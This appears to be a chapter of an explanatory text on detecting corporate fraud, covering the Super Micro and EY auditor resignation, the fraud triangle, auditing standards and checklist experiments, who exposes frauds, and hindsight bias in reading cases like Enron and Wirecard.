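In late July 2024 Super Micro's auditor, EY, raised concerns about governance, transparency and internal controls, and the board set up a special committee to investigate. In August the short seller Hindenburg Research publicly accused the company of manipulating its accounts, and Super Micro delayed its annual report. EY resigned in October during its first audit of the company, so it had no earlier audit opinion to defend.

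In its letter, EY said it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it and was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* calls this remarkably strong language. The wording closely follows the SEC's list of auditor warnings that a company must disclose, so EY was making a formal statement with legal consequences. ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* reports that EY also questioned the company's commitment to integrity and the board's independence from the chief executive.

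EY's resignation as Super Micro's auditor became public on 30 October 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (2024) reports that Super Micro said it disagreed with EY and expected no restatement. An owner had good reason to put the risk of misstatement well above the 8% that follows an ordinary auditor change, because EY had resigned from a large client during an audit and, unusually, had given reasons. But EY had not publicly identified any false figures.

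On 2 December 2024, Super Micro's special committee, working with outside lawyers and forensic accountants, reported no evidence of misconduct by management or the board. It said the facts did not support EY's conclusions (Wollman and Ford, 2024, *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO*). An owner should have discounted these findings somewhat, because the committee was part of the board whose independence EY doubted.

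The committee did find lapses in how the company had rehired nine former employees, and it held the finance chief mainly responsible. CFO Dive reports that Super Micro had also failed to tell EY about a consulting contract with its previous finance chief, who had resigned after an investigation in 2017. Even if every figure in the accounts was correct, this omission supports EY's complaint that it could not rely on the company to keep it informed.

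In February 2025, Super Micro filed its delayed accounts with an audit opinion from its new auditor, BDO. The company reported serious weaknesses in its internal controls but did not restate earlier years. This was better evidence than the committee's report, because BDO had examined the accounts and put its reputation at risk. EY's resignation now looked like a false alarm about misstatement.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president, with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final customer for about $2.5 billion of servers it bought in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors (STL.News, *Super Micro Faces New Shareholder Investigation*, 2026). The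 charges are unproven, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

The 2024 review covered export controls and found no sign that employees had knowingly evaded them. But it looked mainly at shipments that might have gone to Russia, according to National Law Review's *Super Micro’s Export Control Issues* (2026).

In July 2026, Super Micro said it was cooperating with an investigation in Taiwan, was not a target, and had suspended the employees involved, according to Chen (2026), in *Supermicro*. In August, the company announced that a second internal review had found no current senior executive who knew of the alleged diversion, and nothing that made the published accounts less reliable, according to UDN's *Supermicro宣布完成獨立調查以及出口合規機制的強化*. The finding about executives did not cover Liaw, who had already left.

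The indictment makes EY's doubts about integrity look more reasonable, but there is no public evidence that EY knew of the alleged scheme. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China in April and May 2025, months after EY left. Super Micro's accounts could be accurate even if all the charges are true, since a server sold to a disguised buyer brings in real money. The scheme would be closer to organizational drift, because Super Micro says the conduct broke company policy.

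Counting any later trouble as a success would also overstate how well resignations predict problems. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that 18.8% of companies in their data had some kind of bad event within 12 months, so many resignations would be followed by one by chance. An owner should decide in advance what a resignation is supposed to predict. If it is supposed to predict misstatement, nothing made public so far shows that EY's resignation from Super Micro did so.

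## Auditors' checklists of fraud risk factors

Auditing standards include long lists of conditions that should make an auditor suspect fraud, such as bonuses that depend on ambitious profit targets. The American list follows the fraud triangle, the idea that people commit fraud when they have a reason to cheat, a chance to do it and a way to excuse it.

In experiments, checklists of fraud risk factors have led auditors to consider more warning signs, but have done much less to help them recognize a fraud or plan an audit that would find it.

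### From embezzlers to a triangle

The triangle goes back to the criminologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed about 125 prisoners in Illinois, California and Indiana. All had accepted a position of financial trust in good faith and then abused it. As Cressey (1952) reports in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, they had needed no special criminal skills. One accountant said he had learned his methods at school, in lessons on detecting embezzlement. But the prisoners had needed an excuse that let them go on thinking of themselves as honest, such as the idea that they were only "borrowing" the money.

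Cressey saw no practical way to build a formula that would predict such crimes. In at least 80% of cases, neither he nor the prisoner could identify where the excuse had come from.

He also believed that the crime started with a financial problem the person felt unable to share with anyone. In *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, Klenowski and Copes (2013) tested his theory on 25 imprisoned men. They found strong evidence for the excuses, but about half of the men mentioned no such problem. Neither study included honest employees, many of whom must also have had money troubles and access to cash.

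Cressey never used the phrase "fraud triangle", according to *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle* (2021). Wichita State University (2019) traces the triangle diagram to a seminar that Steve Albrecht, an accounting professor, gave at a paper company in the late 1970s. It copies the fire triangle of oxygen, heat and fuel, in which removing any side puts out the fire.

In *Auditing Implications Derived from a Review of Cases and Articles*, Albrecht and Romney (1980) turned a similar idea into a checklist of 78 red flags, grouped under pressures, opportunities and personal characteristics (mainly a lack of integrity). Some flags were things an auditor could hardly ask about, such as a manager's gambling or love affairs. Another was "a highly computerized firm", which would now describe most companies and, by definition, any AI-run firm.

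To check the list, Albrecht and Romney read accounts of 72 past frauds and kept each flag that they could link to at least one of them. They didn't look for the same flags at honest companies, so their check didn't measure false positives. They acknowledged that nobody had yet assessed how well the flags predicted fraud.

Their research also suggests that character is hard to judge from outside. Imprisoned fraudsters resembled college students much more than they resembled other prisoners. However, the researchers found so few managers imprisoned for falsifying accounts that they had to include managers who had embezzled, and people who steal from a company may differ from those who lie on its behalf.

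### The American list

American standard-setters adopted the three headings in SAS No. 99, which applied to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002. The PCAOB later took over this standard, and the current version, AS 2401, gives about 40 examples of risk factors for false accounts. The table shows a few of them, with innocent companies that would also fit.

| Heading | Examples from the list | An innocent company that fits |
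| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentives and pressures | Unusually rapid growth; a need for new financing to stay competitive; pay that depends on aggressive targets | A successful start-up |
| Opportunities | Figures based on estimates that are hard to corroborate; one person dominating management without other controls; bank accounts in tax havens for no clear business reason | A small drug developer with a strong-willed chief executive |
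| Attitudes and rationalizations | Repeated attempts to justify doubtful accounting as immaterial; frequent disputes with the auditor; a habit of promising unrealistic results | A company with an optimistic founder and a difficult auditor |

The PCAOB's separate list of risk factors for theft includes a lack of mandatory vacations for people in key control jobs, because a replacement might notice what the regular employee has been hiding.

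The PCAOB says the order of the examples does not reflect their importance. It also acknowledges that auditors may be unable to observe attitudes and rationalizations. *Implications of the Fraud Triangle for External Auditors* suggests that auditors traditionally concentrated on opportunity, began to consider pressure in the mid-1990s, and have largely ignored rationalization.

Another objection, made by Morales, Gendron and Guénin-Paracini in *The construction of the risky individual and vigilant organization*, is that the triangle presents individuals as the source of moral risk. An auditor who thinks this way will look for a person with a motive and may miss a problem that no one person caused. When Alder Pumps gradually stopped servicing old pumps, for instance, nobody needed an excuse because nobody had done anything that felt wrong. The triangle is a theory of deceit, so it is of little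 use to an owner worried about organizational drift.

### Management override

Suppose Alder's bookkeeper is not allowed to record a sale without a shipping note. This control stops a careless bookkeeper, but the manager can forge the note or order the bookkeeper to record the sale without one. Auditors call this management override. Because it could happen at any company, the PCAOB requires auditors to perform three procedures against it, whatever they think of the managers.

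Auditors test journal entries, which are records of changes to the accounts, by selecting some from the ledger and examining the evidence for them. Entries deserve more attention if they contain round numbers, affect rarely used accounts, come from someone who doesn't normally make entries, or were added after the end of the accounting period with little explanation.

The auditor compares last year's estimates with what actually happened. If Alder expected $10,000 of unpaid bills and ended up with $40,000, its manager may have been unlucky. If nearly every estimate was wrong in the direction that raised profit, the manager is probably biased, and this year's estimates need a closer look.

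When a company makes a large deal outside its normal business, the auditor has to find out why. Warning signs include needless complexity, a counterparty that could not pay without the company's help, and a deal made just before the end of a reporting period and reversed soon afterwards.

Enron's quick repurchases of assets and its Raptors would have failed the last of these. But Enron is a poor test of the procedure, because the standard-setters wrote SAS No. 99 after the company collapsed.

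The journal-entry test is weaker against a fraud that looks routine. If Alder's manager bills an invented customer about $16,700 in the middle of every month through the normal invoicing system, the false sales add up to about $200,000 a year without any entry looking unusual. The auditor would have a better chance of catching this by contacting the customer.

### The revised international standard

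In July 2025 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use, issued *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, its new standard on fraud. It applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025). For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the first such audit will cover 2027 and will probably end in 2028.

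Managers and directors still have the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The IAASB describes these main changes for auditors:

- They must apply a "fraud lens" when they identify and respond to risks, which means considering deceit as part of the whole risk assessment.
- They have to follow a new set of requirements when they find or suspect fraud.
- They must raise fraud matters promptly with management and the board, and disclose more clearly in their published report how they dealt with fraud.

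Ciferi, an auditing blog, adds that the revision deletes two principles about skepticism and will require auditors to reconsider the evidence on fraud near the end of the audit. The old standard lets an auditor accept records as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them. Removing that permission could matter at a company like Wirecard, where the important documents looked genuine.

Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, has adopted the IAASB's revised fraud standard with the same starting date (AUASB, 2025), and Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, published its own revised version in May 2026. In the United States, the body that sets standards for audits of private companies proposed an update days before the IAASB acted (Cohn, *IAASB revises auditor fraud standard*). The PCAOB has also had a project to consider whether AS 2401 needs revising.

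It is too early to know whether the new wording will help auditors catch more fraud. Earlier research gives some reason for doubt, because many auditors who had a list of warning signs, or even knew that the risk was high, still planned weak audits.

### Experiments with checklists

In 1989 Karen Pincus published one of the first tests of a red-flag questionnaire. Auditors who used the questionnaire considered more warning signs, but it did not improve their judgment of a case that involved fraud.

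Asare and Wright (2004) found something similar in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*. They gave 69 auditors a case based on an SEC fraud action, and gave only some of them a standard checklist. Those with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. The checklist used the categories of SAS No. 82, the standard before SAS No. 99, so the result may not apply fully to the present list.

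A likely reason is that a long list draws attention to everything that seems fine. If an auditor answers 40 questions and only three answers are worrying, the other 37 may make the company look safe, even if one of the three is close to proof of fraud.

To weigh the answers properly, an auditor would apply the odds formula to every sign, including the absent ones, which multiply the odds by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate). Suppose, with invented figures, that a checklist has four signs:

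| Sign | Misstating companies that have it | Other companies that have it | Multiplier if present | Multiplier if absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A major customer nobody can find | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Rapid growth | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| A need for financing | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| Profit-linked bonuses | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 0.86 |

If 1% of companies misstate their accounts, the odds before any test are 1 to 99. A company with all three weak signs but no missing customer has

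odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.33³ × 0.81 = about 1 to 52, or a 1.9% chance of misstatement.

A company with only the missing customer has

odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 20 × 0.86³ = about 1 to 8, or an 11% chance.

An auditor who counts signs would worry more about the first company, though the second is about six times as likely to be misstating its financial statements. The calculation treats the signs as independent, but fast-growing companies usually need financing too, so even 1.9% is probably too high for the first company. Auditors can't make this calculation for most of the signs on the PCAOB's list because they don't have the percentages it requires.

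Regulators worried that an auditor who trusted a manager's character would overlook strong pressure or an obvious opportunity to commit fraud. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004) tested a remedy in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*. They asked some of 52 audit managers to rate attitude, opportunity and incentive separately before rating the overall risk. This made the managers respond more to opportunity and incentive, but only when those signs pointed to low risk. Separate ratings made no difference when the signs pointed to high risk, so they did not help with the cases that worried regulators.

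Prompting auditors to connect a company's red flags with its managers' goals looks more promising. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a doctoral dissertation, found that auditors prompted in this way identified more of the relevant fraud risks. At Alder, instead of just noting that the manager has a bonus, an auditor would note that the manager needs $300,000 of profit by 31 December, and would therefore check the last sales of the year.

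### From suspicion to a different audit

Noticing a risk is only useful if the auditor acts on it. *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors* examined 202 real clients of three large audit firms after SAS No. 82 came into force. Auditors changed their procedures or staffing in 20% of the audits in the first year and 31% in the second. The lists may therefore have had some effect on audits, but these figures don't show whether the changes helped auditors find fraud.

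In Asare and Wright's experiment, auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher did not plan more effective procedures. Auditors given a standard audit program planned less effective procedures than those who had none. A higher rating did make auditors more willing to consult a fraud specialist, which may be its main practical benefit.

More information about a risk can make an audit plan worse. Emory Business' *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?* (2012) describes an experiment in which 54 audit seniors, the people who plan and supervise much of an audit, designed tests of a hypothetical client's revenue. Those with better access to information about a serious weakness in the client's controls produced lower-quality plans. Their changes tended to add work without helping to detect the fraud.

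*Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* reports an experiment in which auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less skeptical than those given no risk rating. A high rating did not make senior auditors more skeptical than no rating did. A checklist that lowers the rating, as one did in Asare and Wright's study, could therefore leave an auditor less alert than having no checklist.

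A checklist is still useful for reminding an auditor to ask easily forgotten questions, such as who owns a new supplier. It is much less useful for deciding what the answers mean together, and the auditor has to work out separately which test would expose the fraud.

### The penalty for finding nothing

Auditors also have a personal incentive not to follow up a red flag, because extra checks take time, annoy the client and usually find nothing.

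In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Joseph Brazel and three colleagues had supervisors evaluate a staff member who had investigated an issue. The staff member's reasoning and actions were the same in every version of the case, but the investigation found a misstatement in only some of them. Supervisors gave lower evaluations when it found nothing, even though the investigation had been appropriate. According to IFAC, the international accountants' federation, supervisors did so even when the staff member had kept them informed and they had approved the extra work.

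Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2018) replicated this result. They suspected that supervisors were reacting to the cost overrun, but a remedy based on that idea failed.

The rarity of fraud makes this penalty especially damaging. Suppose 5% of a junior auditor's investigations find a misstatement, and each fruitless one costs the auditor one point in an annual evaluation. To break even, the reward for a successful investigation would have to be

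reward = (0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.05 = 19 points.

An ambitious auditor would do better to accept the client's explanation if the reward were smaller. The F-score's highest cut-off has a precision of 1.4%, so the reward there would have to be about 70 points.

Rewarding auditors for skepticism that finds nothing can backfire. NC State University (2021) reports three experiments in which such rewards made auditors less skeptical on later tasks that contained red flags. The auditors seem to have treated the reward as an unexpected gain and become cautious about risking it. The attitude of senior people may matter more. NC State University also describes a later survey of audit supervisors, in which those who were skeptical by nature gave fairer evaluations. Supervisors' evaluations also depended on how they believed their own partner would view the skepticism.

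A simpler solution may be to leave the auditor less choice. The standard requires auditors to test journal entries in every audit, so nobody has to justify the test, and a supervisor has little reason to blame a junior when it finds nothing. Owners could likewise decide in advance which check each red flag triggers. For example, Alder's owners might require someone to call every new customer that accounts for more than 10% of sales, using a telephone number that did not come from the manager.

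## How early frauds came to light and who exposed them

A phone call to a new customer protects Alder's owners only if someone makes it before the money is gone. How much warning the owners get depends on when a sign first appears, when someone acts on it, and when the fraud becomes public.

Suppose Alder's manager records the false $200,000 sale on 30 December, and the owners receive the accounts in March, showing the jump in receivables. A warehouse worker has wondered since January why the "sold" pumps are still on the shelf, but doesn't write to the owners until October. The fraud becomes public the following April. By then the warning sign has been in the accounts for 13 months, but nobody was looking until the last six.

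Claims that a test works "a year ahead" can mean different things. The Benford's law model's lead time is measured from the start of the misreporting, while Bertomeu and colleagues measured theirs from the SEC's notice, which usually comes years later.

### The F-score before, during and after a misstatement

The misstating companies that Dechow and colleagues studied had an average F-score of about 1.5 in the three years before the misstatement, against 1.9 during it and 1.0 in the three years after. Since the riskiest fifth of all companies begins at about 1.4, the average misstating company already looked risky before the period in which the SEC says it falsified its accounts. (A few very high scores can pull up an average, so a typical company may have scored lower.)

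This head start is hard to use. A score of 1.5 means a yearly risk of about 0.6%, compared with 0.37% for the average company. The later fall to 1.0 doesn't help an owner, and it may leave out the worst cases, because companies that collapse stop publishing accounts.

It is also unclear what the score detects in the early years. Dechow and colleagues compared each company's misstated years with its own earlier years:

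| Measure | Earlier years | Misstated years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working-capital accruals (% of assets) | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Broad accruals (% of assets) | 17.3 | 12.0 |
| Growth in receivables (% of assets) | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Soft assets (% of assets) | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Change in return on assets (percentage points) | +0.9 | −2.6 |

Accruals were just as high before the false accounting began as afterward, and the broad measure of accruals was higher before. If accruals measured false accounting, they should have jumped when it began. Soft assets did grow at that point, and profitability began to fall.

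One of the three explanations Dechow and colleagues offer is the familiar one that managers use up the lawful ways to raise profit before they break the rules. Another is that the manipulation started earlier than the SEC could prove, in which case the warning did not come before it began.

The last explanation is overinvestment. Alder's manager expects a boom, fills the warehouse and gives customers generous credit, so accruals rise for honest reasons. When the boom doesn't come, the manager starts lying to hide the mistake. The fall in profitability fits this explanation well, but it also fits the first one, and both could be true of the same company.

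An owner who asks about the full warehouse in the last case might prevent a fraud before anyone thinks of committing it. The question is worth asking even without a fraud, because the company may never recover the money it has tied up in goods and credit.

### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

Warning signs help only if someone acts on them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) looked for who acted first in 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded those against smaller or foreign companies, those that were dismissed and those that settled for less than $3 million. Most of the remaining companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may have involved negligence or mistakes rather than fraud.

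For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who set off the events that exposed the fraud. A law student and at least one of the researchers coded every case independently, and the researchers coded them all again a year later. They credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive the press usually credits, because others had already set the scandal in motion. Share prices fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the article they identified as the exposure, which suggests that they usually picked the right moment.

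The company revealed the fraud itself in 64 of the 216 cases, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Median length of the alleged fraud (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 1.4 |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 1.2 |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 0.8 |
| Journalists | 20 | 13.2% | 1.3 |
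| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 1.2 |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 1.7 |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 1.9 |
| Customers and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.4 |

Auditors and the SEC, who have a formal duty to police accounts, together exposed 26 frauds, the same number as employees did. The true number for employees may be higher, because a fraud that an employee secretly reported to a journalist would count as the journalist's case.

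The frauds that auditors and the SEC exposed had also lasted longer than most. This doesn't prove that auditors and the SEC were slow, because both groups of cases are small, the researchers capped the length at three years, and false accounts, which made up most of these cases, may take longer to uncover than a misleading sales forecast.

Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which tightened the rules for auditors and boards after Enron, and 24% afterwards. The fraud checklist in SAS No. 99 and a much greater fear of lawsuits arrived at about the same time, so nobody can tell which of the three caused the increase. The Act also gave employees more protection against dismissal, but the share of frauds they exposed fell from 18% to 13%.

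### Access and reward

Dyck and colleagues explain who exposes frauds by how hard it is for a person to learn of a fraud and what the person gains by revealing it. Employees and industry regulators often find evidence while doing their normal work. At Northeast Utilities, an American power company, an engineer came into conflict with management while trying to maintain safety standards. A short seller, by contrast, has to search for a fraud among thousands of honest companies.

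The researchers estimate that having inside access made a group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a given fraud, and that a direct financial reward added 23 points. These estimates are uncertain because they compare only ten groups, and the researchers decided which groups had easy access by checking where people in these same cases had got their information. The effect of access also disappears when the largest frauds are given more weight.

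Better evidence on rewards comes from health care. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The government pays for much of the country's health care, so employees in that industry have a better chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries.

The researchers tested several other explanations for this gap. Weak lawsuits were less common in health care than elsewhere, so the rewards don't seem to have produced many false claims. Employees in other regulated industries were not unusually likely to speak up, and differences in the number of management layers did not explain the gap either. But the percentages imply only about 20 health-care cases, and one executive was the whistleblower in two of them.

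Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities law in 2010. The SEC can now pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million.

### What exposing a fraud costs

Of the employees who were publicly named after exposing a fraud, 82% said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties. Some had to move to another town to escape harassment, and the engineer at Northeast Utilities said he wouldn't come forward again. More than a third of all the employees who exposed a fraud stayed anonymous.

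Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee has an 82% chance of losing $500,000 in future pay:

expected cost = 0.82 × $500,000 = $410,000

The three rewards that Dyck and colleagues could trace were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. About a 1 in 85 chance of receiving $35 million would cover the employee's expected cost, though these whistleblowers waited five to ten years for their money. Without a reward law, an employee may receive nothing to offset the cost. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, offered what he knew to a short seller, a newspaper, a law firm and the government. He received only a small consulting contract from the law firm.

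Auditors also have little to gain from exposing fraud. Half of those that exposed one lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed it. They also did not win significantly more new clients. These figures are rough because only 16 auditors in the sample exposed a fraud, but they are consistent with the experiments in which supervisors rated junior auditors lower for investigations that found nothing.

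Journalists are the exception because breaking a fraud story can help their careers. Three years after breaking one, 6% had moved to a lesser job, compared with 26% of colleagues who had held similar positions. They have more reason to pursue famous companies, since exposing a small, obscure one is unlikely to earn them a national reputation. The typical company that journalists exposed had $11.4 billion of assets, compared with $4.3 billion for all the frauds that outsiders exposed. Journalists' share of cases rises to almost a quarter when cases are weighted by their fines and settlements.

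### How far ahead short sellers move

The count of 22 cases for short sellers is less certain than the others in the table. News reports credited them with only five. Because short sellers have good reasons to hide, including the risk of a lawsuit, Dyck and colleagues also looked at how many of each company's shares investors had sold short in the three months before the exposure. They credited the case to short sellers if that number was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year.

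This rule moved 17 cases, 10 of which had first been credited to the company itself. The rule is generous, because a burst of short selling shows that some traders expected bad news but not that they revealed it.

A three-month window also can't show how early the selling began. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) studied companies in SEC cases and found that unusual short selling built up steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public. The timing at Enron was similar. The Wall Street Journal's Texas edition questioned the profits of energy traders in September 2000. The short seller James Chanos has said that the article led him to study Enron's accounts and that he began betting against the company that November, 11 months before it announced its losses from the partnerships.

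Enron responded to its early critics much as BaFin responded to Wirecard's. When a Fortune reporter was preparing a skeptical article in early 2001, three Enron executives flew to New York to persuade her editors that she was wrong. Enron's chairman complained that the magazine was relying on a source who would profit if the shares fell.

Short sellers can lose a lot of money if they bet against a fraud too early. One who sells 1,000 borrowed shares at $50 has lost $50,000 on paper if the price doubles before the fraud comes out, and may have to close the position. Short sellers attacked Wirecard in 2016, four years before it collapsed. This risk gives short sellers a reason to wait until they think exposure is near, so heavy short selling is likely to appear later than the warning signs in the accounts that prompted it. Investors also short honest companies they consider overpriced, and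 nobody can short a small private firm.

### Frauds inside ordinary organizations

For smaller organizations, the best available figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In 90% of them, people stole or misused their employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The report includes only cases that members chose to submit.

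The typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, and those by owners or executives lasted 23. Financial statement fraud lasted 24 months, so an owner who reads the accounts once a year might see two false sets before the fraud is detected. Those 24 months are longer than the periods in the study of large companies, but that study used the periods named in lawsuits, capped at three years.

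Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly 24% of all cases. Internal audits and management reviews together exposed another 28%. No other method, including external audits, exposed more than 5%.

Organizations with a formal channel for tips, such as a hotline or web form, caught frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months at organizations without one. The channel may not account for the whole difference, because organizations that set one up probably have other good controls too.

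An AI-run firm without employees would lose the source of more than half of these tips. Customers and suppliers, who provided almost a third of them, would still notice missing goods and unpaid bills. But they could warn the owner only if they had a way to reach the owner without going through the firm's agents.

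## Hindsight in the reading of collapsed companies

After a company collapses, the people who suspected fraud early and the signs they noticed are easy to identify, but few investors could tell these warnings from false alarms at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. A related error, outcome bias, is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known when making it.

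Both errors limit what an owner can learn from Enron and Wirecard, because everyone who writes about these companies now knows how they ended.

### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes how the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested hindsight bias. He gave students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence saying how the war had ended. Each got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

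| Ending | Estimate by students who weren't told the ending | Estimate by students told that this ending happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used four events to make 24 comparisons between students who were told of a particular ending and students who were not. Those told of the ending always rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

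The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. In one version of the experiment, students told of a British victory gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those told of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. A footnote about Enron's partnerships may likewise seem more important to someone who knows about the bankruptcy.

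Some of this change could be reasonable, since news of a British victory is evidence that the British were strong. Fischhoff therefore told other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. On average, they still rated that ending 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who hadn't been told did. A reader can't remove the bias just by trying to ignore the outcome.

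Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures.

### Judging an audit after a bankruptcy

Researchers have found similar effects among professionals who evaluate companies and audits. In *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality*, Duh and Lin (2010) asked 42 Taiwanese judges to rate the audit of a toy maker from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good). The auditors knew of several threats to the company but approved its accounts without a warning. Half of the judges also learned that the company went bankrupt the next year and that its investors sued the auditors.

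| Judges | Not told of the bankruptcy | Told of the bankruptcy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Less experienced | 4.36 | 2.90 |
| More experienced | 3.05 | 2.91 |

Duh and Lin conclude that experience reduces hindsight bias. But the experienced judges gave the audit a low rating even without knowing about the bankruptcy, so they may simply have been stricter. The lawsuit may also have influenced the judges who heard about it, and each half of the sample had only 21 people.

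Auditors also seem to be affected, though the evidence is weaker. In *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Experienced And Inexperienced Auditors' Relevance Ratings* (Anderson, 2014), 114 auditors estimated a troubled chemical company's chance of surviving another year. The average estimate was 60.66% among those who weren't told what happened, 54.37% among those told that the company had failed, and 67.00% among those told that it had survived. The last two groups were instructed to ignore the outcome. Their differences from the first group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

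All three groups rated the bad signs as more relevant than the good ones. On a 0-to-6 scale, the gap was 0.63 points among auditors who didn't know the outcome and 1.05 among those told of the failure.

One possible remedy for hindsight bias is to think about how events could have gone differently. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, say that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias. But Duh and Lin describe an American experiment in which asking judges to consider other possible outcomes didn't work. Asking them to consider the interests of the company's employees and creditors as well as its investors did help.

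Outcome bias can distort judgment even when people know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found this in students' ratings of medical decisions and gambles, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) replicated one of their experiments with 692 people. Outcome bias also affects auditors, who are penalized when their investigations find nothing. In the replication by Brazel and colleagues, 89 audit seniors rated the same work 3.26 if it uncovered a misstatement and 1.65 if it didn't, on a scale from −5 to +5. Both ratings were above "met expectations", so the auditor who found nothing got a lower rating but not a bad one.

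Hindsight also makes BaFin's ban on new bets against Wirecard's shares look absurd, because Wirecard turned out to be a fraud. A fair judgment would depend on how often short sellers' fraud accusations are true and what BaFin could have checked at the time. BaFin might still deserve criticism, since the Financial Times had already published specific allegations.

### Companies that looked like Enron and survived

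A reader with no hindsight bias could still draw the wrong lesson from famous frauds. Books and courses about them usually list the signs that the failed companies shared, without counting how many surviving companies also had them.

Suppose eight of the ten collapsed companies in a book had issued shares or debt in the year before they failed. More than 80% of all companies issue some shares or debt in a given year, so this apparent warning sign is about as common among survivors and does not help predict which company will fail.

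Mamaysky similarly argues in *What Does Enron Teach Us About Nvidia* that any stock that has risen a lot probably looked a little like Enron at some point.

The F-score allows a proper count. Enron's 2.76 for 2000 exceeded the "high risk" cut-off of 2.45, as do about 5% of firm-years with no known misstatement and 18.8% of misstating ones. In a market of 7,000 companies with a base rate of 0.37%:

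- misstating companies = 7,000 × 0.0037 = about 26
- correct flags = 26 × 0.188 = about 5
- false flags = 6,974 × 0.05 = about 350

An investor using this cut-off in 2000 would have had a list of about 355 companies, including Enron. The list would have left out about 21 of the 26 misstating companies.

Enron's presence on such a list is also weak evidence that the score works. If someone picked 355 companies at random, the chance of including at least one misstating company would be

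1 − (1 − 0.0037)³⁵⁵ = about 73%.

A list this long will probably contain a future scandal by luck, and people will remember that company and forget the others.

A large sample of SEC cases doesn't entirely solve the selection problem. Dechow and colleagues warn that the SEC may prefer cases in which the share price fell quickly once the manipulation became known, because investors' losses are easier to identify. Signs learned from these cases may therefore partly predict a collapse in the share price rather than false accounts.

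### Did the M-score catch Enron early?

In the spring of 1998, six business students at Cornell University analyzed Enron for a class. They used the M-score and several other tools, and concluded that Enron might be manipulating its earnings. Their report recommended selling the shares, which then cost $48 each. The business school posted the report on its website, so there is a written record of the warning.

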